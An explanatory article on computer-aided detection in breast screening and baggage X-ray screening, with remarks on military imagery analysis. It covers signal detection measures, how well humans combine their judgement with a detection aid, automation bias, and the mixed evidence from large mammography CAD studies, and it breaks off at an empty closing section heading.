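# Computer-aided detection in mammography and baggage screening, and what it shows about military imagery analysts working with automated detectors

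## The search tasks and the measures of success

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places on an image for a human reader, who makes the decision. Radiologists have used it to read screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) since the late 1990s. Screeners at airports and metro stations use X-ray machines that raise an alarm over a suspicious bag, and armed forces now run similar detectors on drone and satellite images. In each field, the hope is that a person with a detector will find more than the person alone, without too many false alarms. Researchers have tested this far more often on radiologists and baggage screeners than on military analysts.

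Whether a detector seems to help depends largely on how it was tested. A detector can help a reader find more targets while making the reader worse at telling targets from harmless things. The same results can also look like a success or a failure depending on the standard used to judge them.

### Three search jobs

A breast radiologist in a screening programme looks at two views of each breast, usually next to the images from the woman's last visit. A cancer may show as a faint mass, a distortion of the tissue or a cluster of tiny calcium specks. The radiologist returns the woman to routine screening or recalls her for more tests. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, put the rate at about seven cancers per 1,000 women. The ten expert readers in their study read a median of 6,000 examinations a year, which would include about 42 cancers. Further imaging or a biopsy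 soon shows whether a recall was right, but a miss usually takes longer to discover. Under double reading, which is usual in European screening and in the Australian service that Soh and colleagues studied, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second may catch what the first overlooked. Otherwise the cancer turns up at the next screening round, or doctors diagnose it between rounds, when it is called an interval cancer. An audit can take years to establish whether a single reader meets the national standard.

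A baggage screener looks at a coloured X-ray image of a closed bag, typically for seconds, and decides whether to pass it or send it to be searched by hand. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, lists four difficulties from earlier research: the forbidden item may be barely visible, the screener does not know which of many such items to expect, a bag may hold more than one, and most bags hold none. Nobody knows the exact share of bags that hold one, because nobody opens the bags that pass. A screener may regularly find forgotten pocket knives but work for years without seeing a bomb. The hand search shows at once whether an alarm was right, but the screener never hears about a missed item. Airports provide part of this missing feedback through threat image projection, which inserts stored images of threats into the live stream and records whether the screener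 reports them.

An imagery analyst interprets aerial, drone or satellite images for military or intelligence purposes. The targets may be vehicles, aircraft, missile launchers or the earthworks around them. They are small and seen from an unfamiliar viewpoint, and an adversary may have hidden them. The prevalence of targets varies widely. One image of an airfield can contain thirty aircraft, while a week of images of open desert can contain no targets. Confirmation has to come from another source, such as a later image, another sensor or a person on the ground, and many calls are never confirmed. False alarms are also harder to measure than in baggage screening. Each bag gets one verdict, so an auditor can count the bags without a threat, but a satellite image has no natural number of "places without a target". An analyst's false alarms therefore often have to be reported as a count per image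 or per square kilometre.

### Where the machine enters

A machine can be used at four points in these jobs. It can place prompts (marks on the image) while the reader reads, as in Zhou's simulated metro checkpoint, where a red rectangle surrounded the suspected item and a message such as "Danger" or "Safe" appeared at the bottom of the screen. It can also show its prompts only after the reader has finished a first reading, and the reader then looks again only at the marked places. In both arrangements the human sees every image and can, in principle, correct any error the machine makes.

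The machine can also sort the images before anyone reads them. In one of Zhou's conditions, the system dimmed and hid every image it judged safe, and the participant rechecked only the rest. With Zhou's settings of 100 images and 30 forbidden items, a system that was right 70% of the time would hide 58 images, 9 of them containing a forbidden item. At 90% reliability, it would hide 66 images, 3 of them containing a forbidden item. Even a skilled screener would miss those items, because the screener never sees them. In milder forms of sorting, a screening service can send low-scoring mammograms to one reader instead of the usual two, or put the most suspicious images at the front of the queue. At the other extreme, the machine decides alone, and the whole system's error rates are the machine's own.

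### Counting hits and false alarms

Every yes-or-no call on an image falls into one of four boxes.

| | Target present | No target |
|---|---|---|
| Reader calls it positive | Hit | False alarm |
| Reader calls it negative | Miss | Correct rejection |

Sensitivity, which baggage researchers call the hit rate, is the share of images containing a target that the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of images without a target that the reader calls negative, or one minus the false alarm rate. Each is calculated from a single column of the table, so neither depends directly on how common targets are. Positive predictive value is calculated from the top row and is the share of positive calls that are correct. It depends strongly on prevalence, the share of all images that contain a target.

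Suppose a reader examines 10,000 images, 50 of which contain a target. The prevalence is 0.5%, a little below the rate of cancers in mammography. The reader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The reader then starts using a detector, whose false prompts (marks on places with no target) lower specificity to 87%. Sensitivity stays the same.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 87% |
|---|---|---|
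| Targets found, of 50 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| False alarms, of 9,950 | 995 | 1,293.5 |
| All positive calls | 1,037.5 | 1,336 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |

(The halves are averages over many such batches.) The loss of three percentage points of specificity produces about 300 extra false alarms, each of which means a woman called back for tests, a bag searched or a report that another analyst has to check. The reader's false alarms for every target found rise from 23 to 30. If the detector had also raised sensitivity to 90%, the reader would have found 2.5 more targets, with about 119 extra false alarms for each. No statistic can determine whether that is a good trade, because it depends on how much harm a miss does.

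Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct, is nearly useless here. The reader in the left-hand column is right on about 90% of images, but someone who passed every image without looking would be right on 99.5%.

### Skill and readiness to say yes

Sensitivity alone is no safer a guide, because anyone can raise it by saying yes more often. Suppose a reader with a sensitivity of 85% and a false alarm rate of 10% also reports every image marked by a machine that marks one in ten at random. Sensitivity rises to 86.5% and the false alarm rate rises to 19%, even though the machine has added no information.

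Signal detection theory offers a way to tell this kind of gain from a real one. As Landy, in *Signal detection theory*, explains, it lets an experimenter estimate how well an observer discriminates separately from how inclined the observer is to answer yes. The theory assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. Images with targets give more on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a cut-off point, the decision criterion. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their common standard deviation, is d′ (d-prime):

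d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. An observer who guesses has a d′ of 0, and one with a d′ of 5 is nearly perfect. The reader in the first column of the worked example has a d′ of 1.04 + 1.28, or 2.32. In the second column it is 2.16, so the detector has made this reader slightly worse at telling targets from non-targets. If the reader had only become more willing to say yes, a false alarm rate of 13% would have come with a sensitivity of 88%. With the random machine, d′ drops to 1.98, even though sensitivity rises.

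The position of the criterion is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. Zero means no leaning either way, a positive value means reluctance to say yes, and a negative value means eagerness. An online supplement titled *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the rule for the best position when both kinds of error are equally bad. With p for prevalence, the observer should say yes only if the evidence favours a target by a ratio of at least β\* = (1 − p)/p, which corresponds to c\* = log(β\*)/d′. At 50% prevalence β\* is 1 and the ideal criterion is neutral. At 0.5% it is 199, and our reader should report only 13% of the targets, six or seven of the 50, with about three false alarms, which is absurd as a policy.

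Nobody wants a screening service run like that, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. The reader's actual behaviour, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, is the best policy at this d′ and prevalence if one miss is as bad as about 150 false alarms. By that standard, the earlier trade of 119 false alarms per extra target would be worth making.

The formula for d′ holds only if the two bell curves have the same width, and a single pair of hit and false alarm rates is not enough to check this. Small differences in d′ between readers with very different criteria may therefore not reflect real differences in sensitivity.

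### What an ideal pair could reach

If a reader and a machine each have a certain d′, how good could they be together? The best possible rule is for each to state how strong the evidence looks and then to add the two statements up, giving more weight to the better observer. If their errors are independent, the pair reaches

d′ of the pair = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Two observers with a d′ of 2.5 each could together reach a d′ of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. Adding their reports doubles the separation between target and non-target from 2.5 to 5. The random errors partly cancel, so their spread grows only by a factor of √2, and the combined d′ is 5/√2, or 3.54.

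The gain comes entirely from errors cancelling, which requires the two observers to make their errors on different images. A reader and a machine often make errors on the same images, because dense tissue hides a tumour from both, as a laptop battery hides a blade and camouflage netting hides a truck. If r is the correlation between their errors, two observers with the same d′ together reach d′ × √(2/(1 + r)). The table applies this formula to two observers who each have a d′ of 2.5, with the false alarm rate held at 10% and the 50 targets from the earlier example.

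| Correlation of errors | d′ of the pair | Sensitivity | Targets found, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.54 | 98.8% | 49.4 |
| 0.25 | 3.16 | 97.0% | 48.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.89 | 94.6% | 47.3 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 88.8% | 44.4 |

A second observer who makes exactly the same errors as the first adds nothing. A detector's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help. A mediocre detector can be more useful than an excellent one if it finds targets that people overlook and the excellent one finds those they would have found anyway.

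Real pairs usually do worse than even correlated errors would explain, because people do not combine the two opinions well. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the shortfall in three experiments with about 40 people each, mostly students. Participants judged whether a field of random dots was mainly orange or mainly blue, alone or with an aid that was right 93% of the time (d′ of 3). Bartlett and McCarley generated the aid's errors at random, so correlated errors cannot explain the shortfall they found. The aid raised participants' d′ by about 0.5, but left it about 1 below the ideal. In the first experiment, aided participants had 90% hits and 10% false alarms, and would have done better by always following the aid, which would have given them 93% and 7%.

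Participants did no better when the aid reported the strength of its evidence than when it gave only a verdict, and awarding points for correct answers made no visible difference. Bartlett and McCarley modelled seven strategies for combining the aid's answer with the participant's own. The one that came closest to the observed d′ was crude, accepting the aid's answer on a randomly chosen 93% of trials and the participant's own on the rest. It did not match the way participants shifted their criterion, so how people combine the two opinions remains an open question.

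The shortfall found with dots also appears with more realistic images, and seems to be larger there. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for knives in X-ray images of bags, again with a 93%-reliable aid. Their results came closest to the least efficient model in the comparison, in which the person follows the aid half the time. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports similarly poor use of an aid by people who compared faces. In *Leaving money on the table*, an experiment with 127 people, aided performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest, which is when relying on the aid would have helped most.

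### Automation bias

The students in these experiments mostly trusted the aid too little. Bartlett and McCarley, following earlier authors, call this disuse, and they call the opposite habit of acting on an aid's output uncritically misuse. Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, falls under misuse. It leads to errors of omission, where the reader misses a target because the machine did not mark it, and errors of commission, where the reader accepts something the machine marked wrongly.

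Neither form of bias is easy to prove from error counts, because a sensible reader should follow the detector to some extent. If the reader of the 10,000 images has a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it marks 1,040 images, of which 45, or one in 23, contain a target. The 8,960 unmarked images contain 5 targets, or one in 1,792. A reader who searches the unmarked images less eagerly is responding correctly to the odds, but will sometimes miss a target as a result. To show bias, a researcher has to compare readers' performance on the same images with and without the detector, look separately at the images where the detector was wrong, and find that performance falls more on those images than the detector's accuracy would justify.

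### Compared with whom?

Whether a detector "helps" often depends on what the comparison is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, all of which reported results for people alone, for the machine alone and for the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. Across the same experiments, the combination did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

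When people outperformed the machine, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the machine outperformed people, the two together did worse than the machine alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, the machine alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The result for hotel reviews is a gain of 14 points compared with people alone, or a loss of 4 compared with the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at the task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine.

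This average covers very different tasks, and many of the participants were crowdworkers or students. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the meta-analysis, objects that such experiments give people little chance to learn how to work with the aid. The objection is fair for radiologists, who may use one system for years. But feedback alone is probably not enough. Bartlett and McCarley's participants were told after every trial whether they had been right and still fell well short, though they had only 45 minutes to learn.

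Anyone deciding whether to buy a detector should compare it with what the organisation would do without it. If one person reads each image today, the comparison is with one unaided reader. If the service uses double reading, one reader with a machine has to match two readers, which is hard to do on sensitivity. Two independent readers with the worked example's 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity would together find 49 of the 50 targets if the service recalled whenever either said yes. They would also raise about 1,890 false alarms, which is why screening services commonly settle disagreements by discussion or a third reader. A study that finds one reader does better with a machine than without one does not show whether the machine can replace the second reader.

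Vendors and users most often leave out the comparison with the machine alone. If the machine alone beats the combination, the human is reducing accuracy, though there may still be good legal or ethical reasons to keep a human in charge. Zhou's metro study compares the screener and machine as a pair with the machine alone, but it has no unaided condition, so it cannot show how much the machine helped the screener. With simple "Danger" or "Safe" messages, the pair's d′ exceeded the machine's by about 70% when the machine was 70% reliable and by 11% when it was 90% reliable. With graded messages and the 90% machine, the pair's d′ was 1.87, against 2.56 for the machine alone. Each group had only six students, and Zhou excluded one participant because his accuracy was lower than the machine's, which biases the comparison in the pair's favour.

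### Reader studies and studies of routine work

In a reader study, readers judge a prepared set of images whose true state is known. Other studies follow routine work, with real patients or passengers, and record the outcomes. For instance, *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2,937,312 readings from Norwegian breast screening to see whether performance changed with an image's position in the batch.

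Studies at natural prevalence often need very large numbers of images. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 85% to 90% between two separate groups, a researcher needs roughly 680 targets in each group by the standard formula. At a prevalence of 0.5%, that is more than 130,000 images per group. Soh and colleagues point out that specificity is also ill-defined in the clinic, since only later screening rounds can show which normal findings were correct, and some cases are never resolved. A reader study avoids both problems. The organiser includes targets in perhaps half of the images and has the same readers judge the same images with and without the machine.

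People may read differently in a test than in routine work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) checked this directly. According to a news summary, *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, the researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the session, where half the cases were positive.

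*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) reports that nine radiologists did significantly better, and varied less from one another, when they originally judged mammograms in the clinic than when they reread them in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues found fair agreement between test and clinic, with somewhat higher scores in the test. Their study design may explain part of that difference. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity near 50%. On a second look, a reader would probably catch some of the missed cancers by luck alone. A test score can therefore overestimate or underestimate routine performance, and nobody can say in advance which. The US Food and Drug Administration, which clears detection software for sale to hospitals, covers sources of bias in retrospective reader studies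 in an appendix to its guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022).

Such distortions partly cancel out when the same people read with and without the machine in the same laboratory. But an enriched set also changes how often the machine's marks are correct. The detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right in nine of ten marks when half the images contain a target, and in one of 23 when prevalence is 0.5%. Readers who learn to trust the marks in the first setting may well learn to dismiss them in the second. The simulated baggage experiments of 2022 count somewhat against this worry, since they varied prevalence and found that people used the aid about equally badly throughout. However, no laboratory session comes close to routine rates, because at 0.5% a participant who judged 200 images would see only about one target.

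## Testing a detection aid in practice: mammography from 1998 to 2015

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography in 1998. By 2012 most American screening mammograms were read with CAD, and by 2015 researchers had analysed more than two million routine mammograms and mostly found that it gave little or no benefit. The software in these studies predates deep learning, so its failures are not evidence about current detectors. The history still shows how an aid can do well in early tests and then disappoint when targets are as rare as they are in routine use.

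### Read first, then look at the prompts

The first system was the M1000 ImageChecker, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. It scanned each film with a laser and searched the digital image for possible signs of cancer. A monitor then displayed the mammogram with markers on the suspicious places. The approval order in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes the device as a guard against oversights, for use after the radiologist's initial reading. The radiologist read the film, switched on the prompts, and then re-examined the marked places on the film.

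A second rule, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of screening technology, is that radiologists must not dismiss a suspicious finding of their own just because CAD did not mark it. A radiologist who follows both rules can use CAD to add recalls but never to cancel one. The aided reading should then find at least as many cancers as the unaided reading, with more false alarms as the only drawback.

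### The evidence for approval

When it announced its approval of ImageChecker, the FDA (1998) estimated that routine screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found. Radiologists had overlooked about half of the missed cancers, and the other half had features that looked benign. A prompt mainly helps with the overlooked half, or about 10 cancers in every 100. The manufacturer's studies covered more than 40,000 mammograms, and the FDA reported that ImageChecker had raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. To do that by catching only overlooked cancers, it would have had to catch about eight in ten of them. The agency's advisory panel nevertheless endorsed the device unanimously (*R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, The Gray Sheet).

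Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, point out that the early studies supporting CAD took place in laboratories and tested whether the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. Such tests don't show how well CAD works in a clinic, where a radiologist may dismiss a correct prompt. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have cut the misses by 77%. That would have raised sensitivity to about 95%, which no later study of routine practice came near.

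A more realistic test came in 2001, when Freer and Ulissey followed 12,860 women at a community breast centre. The radiologist recorded a decision without CAD, then looked at the prompts and recorded a second one. According to the summary in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the radiologist alone found 41 of 49 cancers and the software marked 40. With the prompts, the radiologist found the other eight, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer.

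The strengths of this design are that the prevalence is natural and the same reader judges the same woman both times. But if the reader follows the rules, the second decision can only add to the first, so the design cannot detect harm to sensitivity. A radiologist who knows that prompts are coming may also search less carefully the first time, and CAD is then credited with cancers that the radiologist would otherwise have found.

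A gain in sensitivity can mislead when recalls of women without cancer also rise. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had originally been read as negative, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. By the formula given earlier, d′ was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, so nearly all of the extra sensitivity came from a greater readiness to recall.

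### Hundreds of false prompts for each marked cancer

*Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), the Group Health Research Institute's release on Lehman and colleagues' study, gives a rate of around three false prompts per mammogram. Lehman and colleagues counted 3,159 cancers in 625,625 mammograms, or about 5 per 1,000. The figures below assume that the software marks 82% of cancers, as it did in Freer and Ulissey's clinic.

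| | Per 1,000 mammograms | Per year, for a radiologist who reads 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False prompts | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Cancers present | 5.0 | 10 |
| Cancers the software marks | 4.1 | 8 |
| Extra cancers found, at Freer and Ulissey's rate | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A reader therefore saw about 730 false prompts for every cancer marked. The reader would have found most of the marked cancers anyway, so each extra cancer found meant rejecting about 4,800 false prompts. Lehman and colleagues estimated 2,000 to 4,000, based on what they call the most optimistic view of CAD, that it finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women.

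The reader also could not learn much from the presence of a prompt alone, because in the study of 120 old mammograms the software placed at least one prompt on 82% of the cancer-free cases. Only a prompt's location was informative, and the reader had to judge each location separately.

Radiologists rejected nearly all of the prompts (97.4% in one study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites), but there were so many that even a low error rate could cause many unnecessary recalls. If a reader wrongly acts on one false prompt in 100, and each is on a different woman whom the reader would otherwise have passed, the reader recalls 30 extra women per 1,000, which lowers specificity by about three percentage points.

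### Seven American facilities before and after CAD

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues found a fall of that size in routine practice. Ridley (2007) reported their results and the reactions of other specialists in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. The team had records of 429,345 screening mammograms from 222,135 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker during that time, and six of those used it for every screening mammogram.

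At those seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% before CAD to 87.2% after it. Biopsies rose by about 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, and positive predictive value dropped from 4.1% to 3.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.32). Cancer detection hardly changed, at 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each extra cancer found, whereas Freer and Ulissey's earlier figures worked out to 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer.

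The team concluded that CAD reduced accuracy. They based this mainly on the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a reader will rate a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. The area across all 43 facilities was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without, after adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities.

In the raw figures from the seven facilities that adopted CAD, d′ was 2.15 before adoption and 2.13 after. These readers seem to have become more willing to recall women without becoming noticeably worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. The claim of lower accuracy therefore depends heavily on the comparison with other facilities and on how well the adjustment worked. The evidence for a rise in false alarms is stronger.

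The study was too small to show whether CAD improved sensitivity. Only 156 women whose mammograms were read with CAD had cancer, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 77% to 89%. Fenton's team calculated that a study with good statistical power would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

### One British reader with CAD against two without

A year later, a British trial led by Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen produced a much better result for CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports on 31,057 women at three screening centres in England. The trial tested whether one reader with CAD could match the usual double reading.

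The researchers randomly assigned women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the information comes from the 28,723 women whose films were read both ways. Yee (2008), in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, adds that the readers were 17 radiologists, two breast clinicians and eight radiographers trained to interpret films, and that they used a later version of ImageChecker than the American facilities had.

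Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and single reading with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with one reader and CAD. For every 1,000 women screened, a service using CAD could avoid 1,000 second readings but would recall about five more women. Gilbert told Yee that services using CAD should have another reader review the recalls to keep the rate down, which would add back some of the second readings.

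The two procedures found nearly the same number of cancers, but they disagreed on many of them. The 227 cancers appear to be all those that either procedure found. If so, both procedures found 170 of them, double reading alone found 29, and single reading with CAD alone found 28. With 57 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity extends about 6.5 percentage points either way. Gilbert's team acknowledged that the trial overestimated sensitivity for both procedures because data on interval cancers were not yet complete. Any interval cancer that both procedures missed would lower the two figures about equally.

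### Digital mammograms with and without CAD

By the time Lehman and colleagues did their study, most American facilities had replaced film with digital mammography. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 mammograms and read the other 129,807 without it.

Lehman and colleagues found no gain in accuracy with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. Lehman and colleagues also did not find the increase in false alarms that Fenton's team had reported. The recall rate was 8.7% with CAD and 9.1% without it.

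Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%), and their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD keeps differences in skill between CAD users and non-users from affecting the result.

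Still, this finding rests on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which at the study's usual cancer rate would include about 226 cancers. They missed about 24 of them at a sensitivity of 89.6%, and would have missed about 38 at the lower sensitivity they had with CAD. A difference of about 14 cancers is weak evidence that CAD makes radiologists miss more, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. If the effect is real, the cause may be automation bias, which experiments on how readers respond to prompts could test.

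### Why the British and American results can both be right

The table puts the main results side by side, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

| Study and condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven US facilities, before CAD | 80.4% | 90.2% | 2.15 |
| Seven US facilities, after CAD | 84.0% | 87.2% | 2.13 |
| British trial, two readers | 87.7% | 97.4% | 3.10 |
| British trial, one reader with CAD | 87.2% | 96.9% | 3.00 |
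| Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | 87.3% | 91.4% | 2.51 |
| Lehman and colleagues, with CAD | 85.3% | 91.6% | 2.43 |
| The 107 radiologists, without CAD | 89.6% | 89.6% | 2.52 |
| The 107 radiologists, with CAD | 83.3% | 90.7% | 2.29 |

Gilbert's team in Britain compared one reader using CAD with two unaided readers, whereas the American researchers compared one reader using CAD with one unaided reader. The British trial had no group of single readers working without CAD, so Gilbert's team could not directly measure what CAD added.

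CAD's benefit to a single reader in the British trial can be estimated indirectly. According to Yee, earlier research had found that double reading detects 4% to 14% more cancers than single reading. At those rates, a single unaided reader in the trial would have found between 175 and 191 of the 227 cancers. A single reader with CAD found 198, so CAD would have added between 7 and 23. But the trial's uncertainty is about 15 cancers either way, so if double reading's advantage is near the bottom of its range, the result is consistent with CAD adding none.

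Chance may not explain the whole difference, however. In Lehman and colleagues' main comparison, the upper limit of the confidence interval is a gain in sensitivity of about one percentage point with CAD, which is less than the smallest benefit usually credited to a second reader. CAD may have worked better in the British trial. Its readers were following a research protocol, and Fenton and his colleagues suggested, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that radiologists in ordinary practice may follow the rules for using CAD less strictly. British readers also recalled fewer than 4% of women, against roughly 9% in the American data. Readers who recall so few women probably dismiss more borderline cancers that a CAD prompt could help them catch, though none of these studies tested that.

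On this evidence, a British centre could reasonably have considered replacing its second reader with CAD. An American clinic with one reader per mammogram had no second reader to replace, and the American studies gave it little reason to expect CAD to find more cancers.

### Other explanations for the American results

Several specialists told Ridley that Fenton's team had been unfair to CAD. Stamatia Destounis of the Elizabeth Wende Breast Clinic in Rochester, New York, argued that the radiologists who used it had less experience with mammography and were still learning to respond to the prompts. Fenton replied that the seven facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months and that leaving out the first three months made no substantive difference. Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, and their results did not change either. A learning period could still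 have affected the 2007 figures, but it does not explain why CAD showed no benefit later.

The objection that the equipment was old was stronger in 2007, because Fenton's data came from film mammograms and early versions of one product. The digital data from 2003 to 2009 partly support the objection, since the extra false alarms had disappeared by then. Better software may be the reason, or radiologists may have learned to ignore the prompts. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study with digital mammograms in which the prompts did not affect radiologists' decisions. Either way, the move to digital images did not produce the gain in sensitivity promised when the technology was approved in 1998.

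Non-random adoption is harder to rule out. American facilities chose whether to use CAD, and those that adopted it differed from the rest. Before adoption, the seven facilities in the 2007 study had younger patients with less dense breasts than the facilities that never used CAD, and their specificity was 90.2%, against 89.2%. After adoption, their specificity fell to 87.2%, while their patients and radiologists stayed much the same. A drift back towards the average would not alone explain this fall, because it went well below the average.

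A before-and-after comparison controls for all constant differences between facilities, but not for other changes that happen at the same time, such as new management or new equipment. With only seven facilities, the effects of these changes may not cancel out. Fenton's team accepted that factors they had not measured could explain their results.

Lehman and colleagues had a similar problem. About 34% of the women whose mammograms were read without CAD were Asian or Pacific Islander, compared with 7% of those whose mammograms were read with it, so the two sets of mammograms must have come largely from different places. The researchers adjusted for race and ethnicity, region, age and the time since the last mammogram. They also compared how 107 radiologists performed with and without CAD, which controlled for individual skill but not for differences between the sites where they worked. Radiologists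 may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse than it was.

Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) answered some of the criticism with a larger study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, which used more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women. The data came from 90 facilities in seven states and ran from 1998 to 2006 (MDedge, *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*). CAD again lowered specificity and did not raise sensitivity, according to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. The study is not a fully independent confirmation of the 2007 study, because some of its data came from the same consortium of registries and the same years.

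### Early cancers and the limits of sensitivity

The most interesting objection to these studies is that their measure of sensitivity counted a cancer as missed only if doctors diagnosed it within about a year of a negative mammogram. A cancer that the radiologist overlooked but that went undiagnosed for longer did not count.

Suppose 50 women have a cancer that is visible on their mammograms. Without CAD, radiologists find 40 of the cancers, another five are diagnosed within the year, and the last five go undetected until the next screening. Because those last five aren't counted as missed, measured sensitivity is 40 out of 45, or 89%, though the true figure is 80%. If CAD then helps radiologists find those five, measured sensitivity rises only one point, to 45 out of 50, or 90%, while true sensitivity rises ten points.

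With this gain, the detection rate would at first rise from 40 to 45. It would drop back in later years, because cancers found early would no longer be there to find at the next round. Over the longer term, a good aid should help radiologists find cancers when they are smaller and at an earlier stage, and there should be fewer interval cancers. Tommy Cupples, a radiologist who had researched CAD, complained to Ridley that the 2007 study had not looked at the size and stage of the cancers.

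The 2011 follow-up found no improvement in the stage, size or lymph-node status of invasive cancers with CAD. Lehman and colleagues recorded 0.76 interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without, a difference well within chance, though it favoured reading without CAD. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton, Xing and colleagues, 2013) linked CAD to earlier diagnosis of invasive cancer in older women on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, and to more diagnostic testing of women who did not have cancer. The evidence on stage therefore conflicts, and because none of these studies was randomised, it is hard to know which result to trust.

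CAD more consistently affected the detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct but have not spread into the surrounding tissue. After the seven facilities adopted CAD, detection of DCIS rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, while detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the share of detected cancers that were DCIS rose from 28% to 37%. Lehman and colleagues also found more DCIS with CAD (1.2 cases per 1,000, compared with 0.9 without it) and almost no difference for invasive cancer.

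This is probably because DCIS often appears as tiny calcium specks (calcifications), which the software was better at marking than masses. In the study of 120 old mammograms, it marked both visible clusters of calcifications at cancer sites but only 16 of 41 opacities.

Whether finding more DCIS counts as a success depends on what would have happened to the women otherwise. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography would progress to invasive disease. Fenton answered that many of these tumours may grow so slowly that no one would ever have diagnosed them in the woman's lifetime, or that ordinary mammography would still have caught them at an early invasive stage. A woman whose tumour would never have been diagnosed has treatment she did not need. Counting cancers cannot settle this disagreement, which would take evidence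 on deaths from breast cancer that none of these studies collected.

### Payment without proof of benefit

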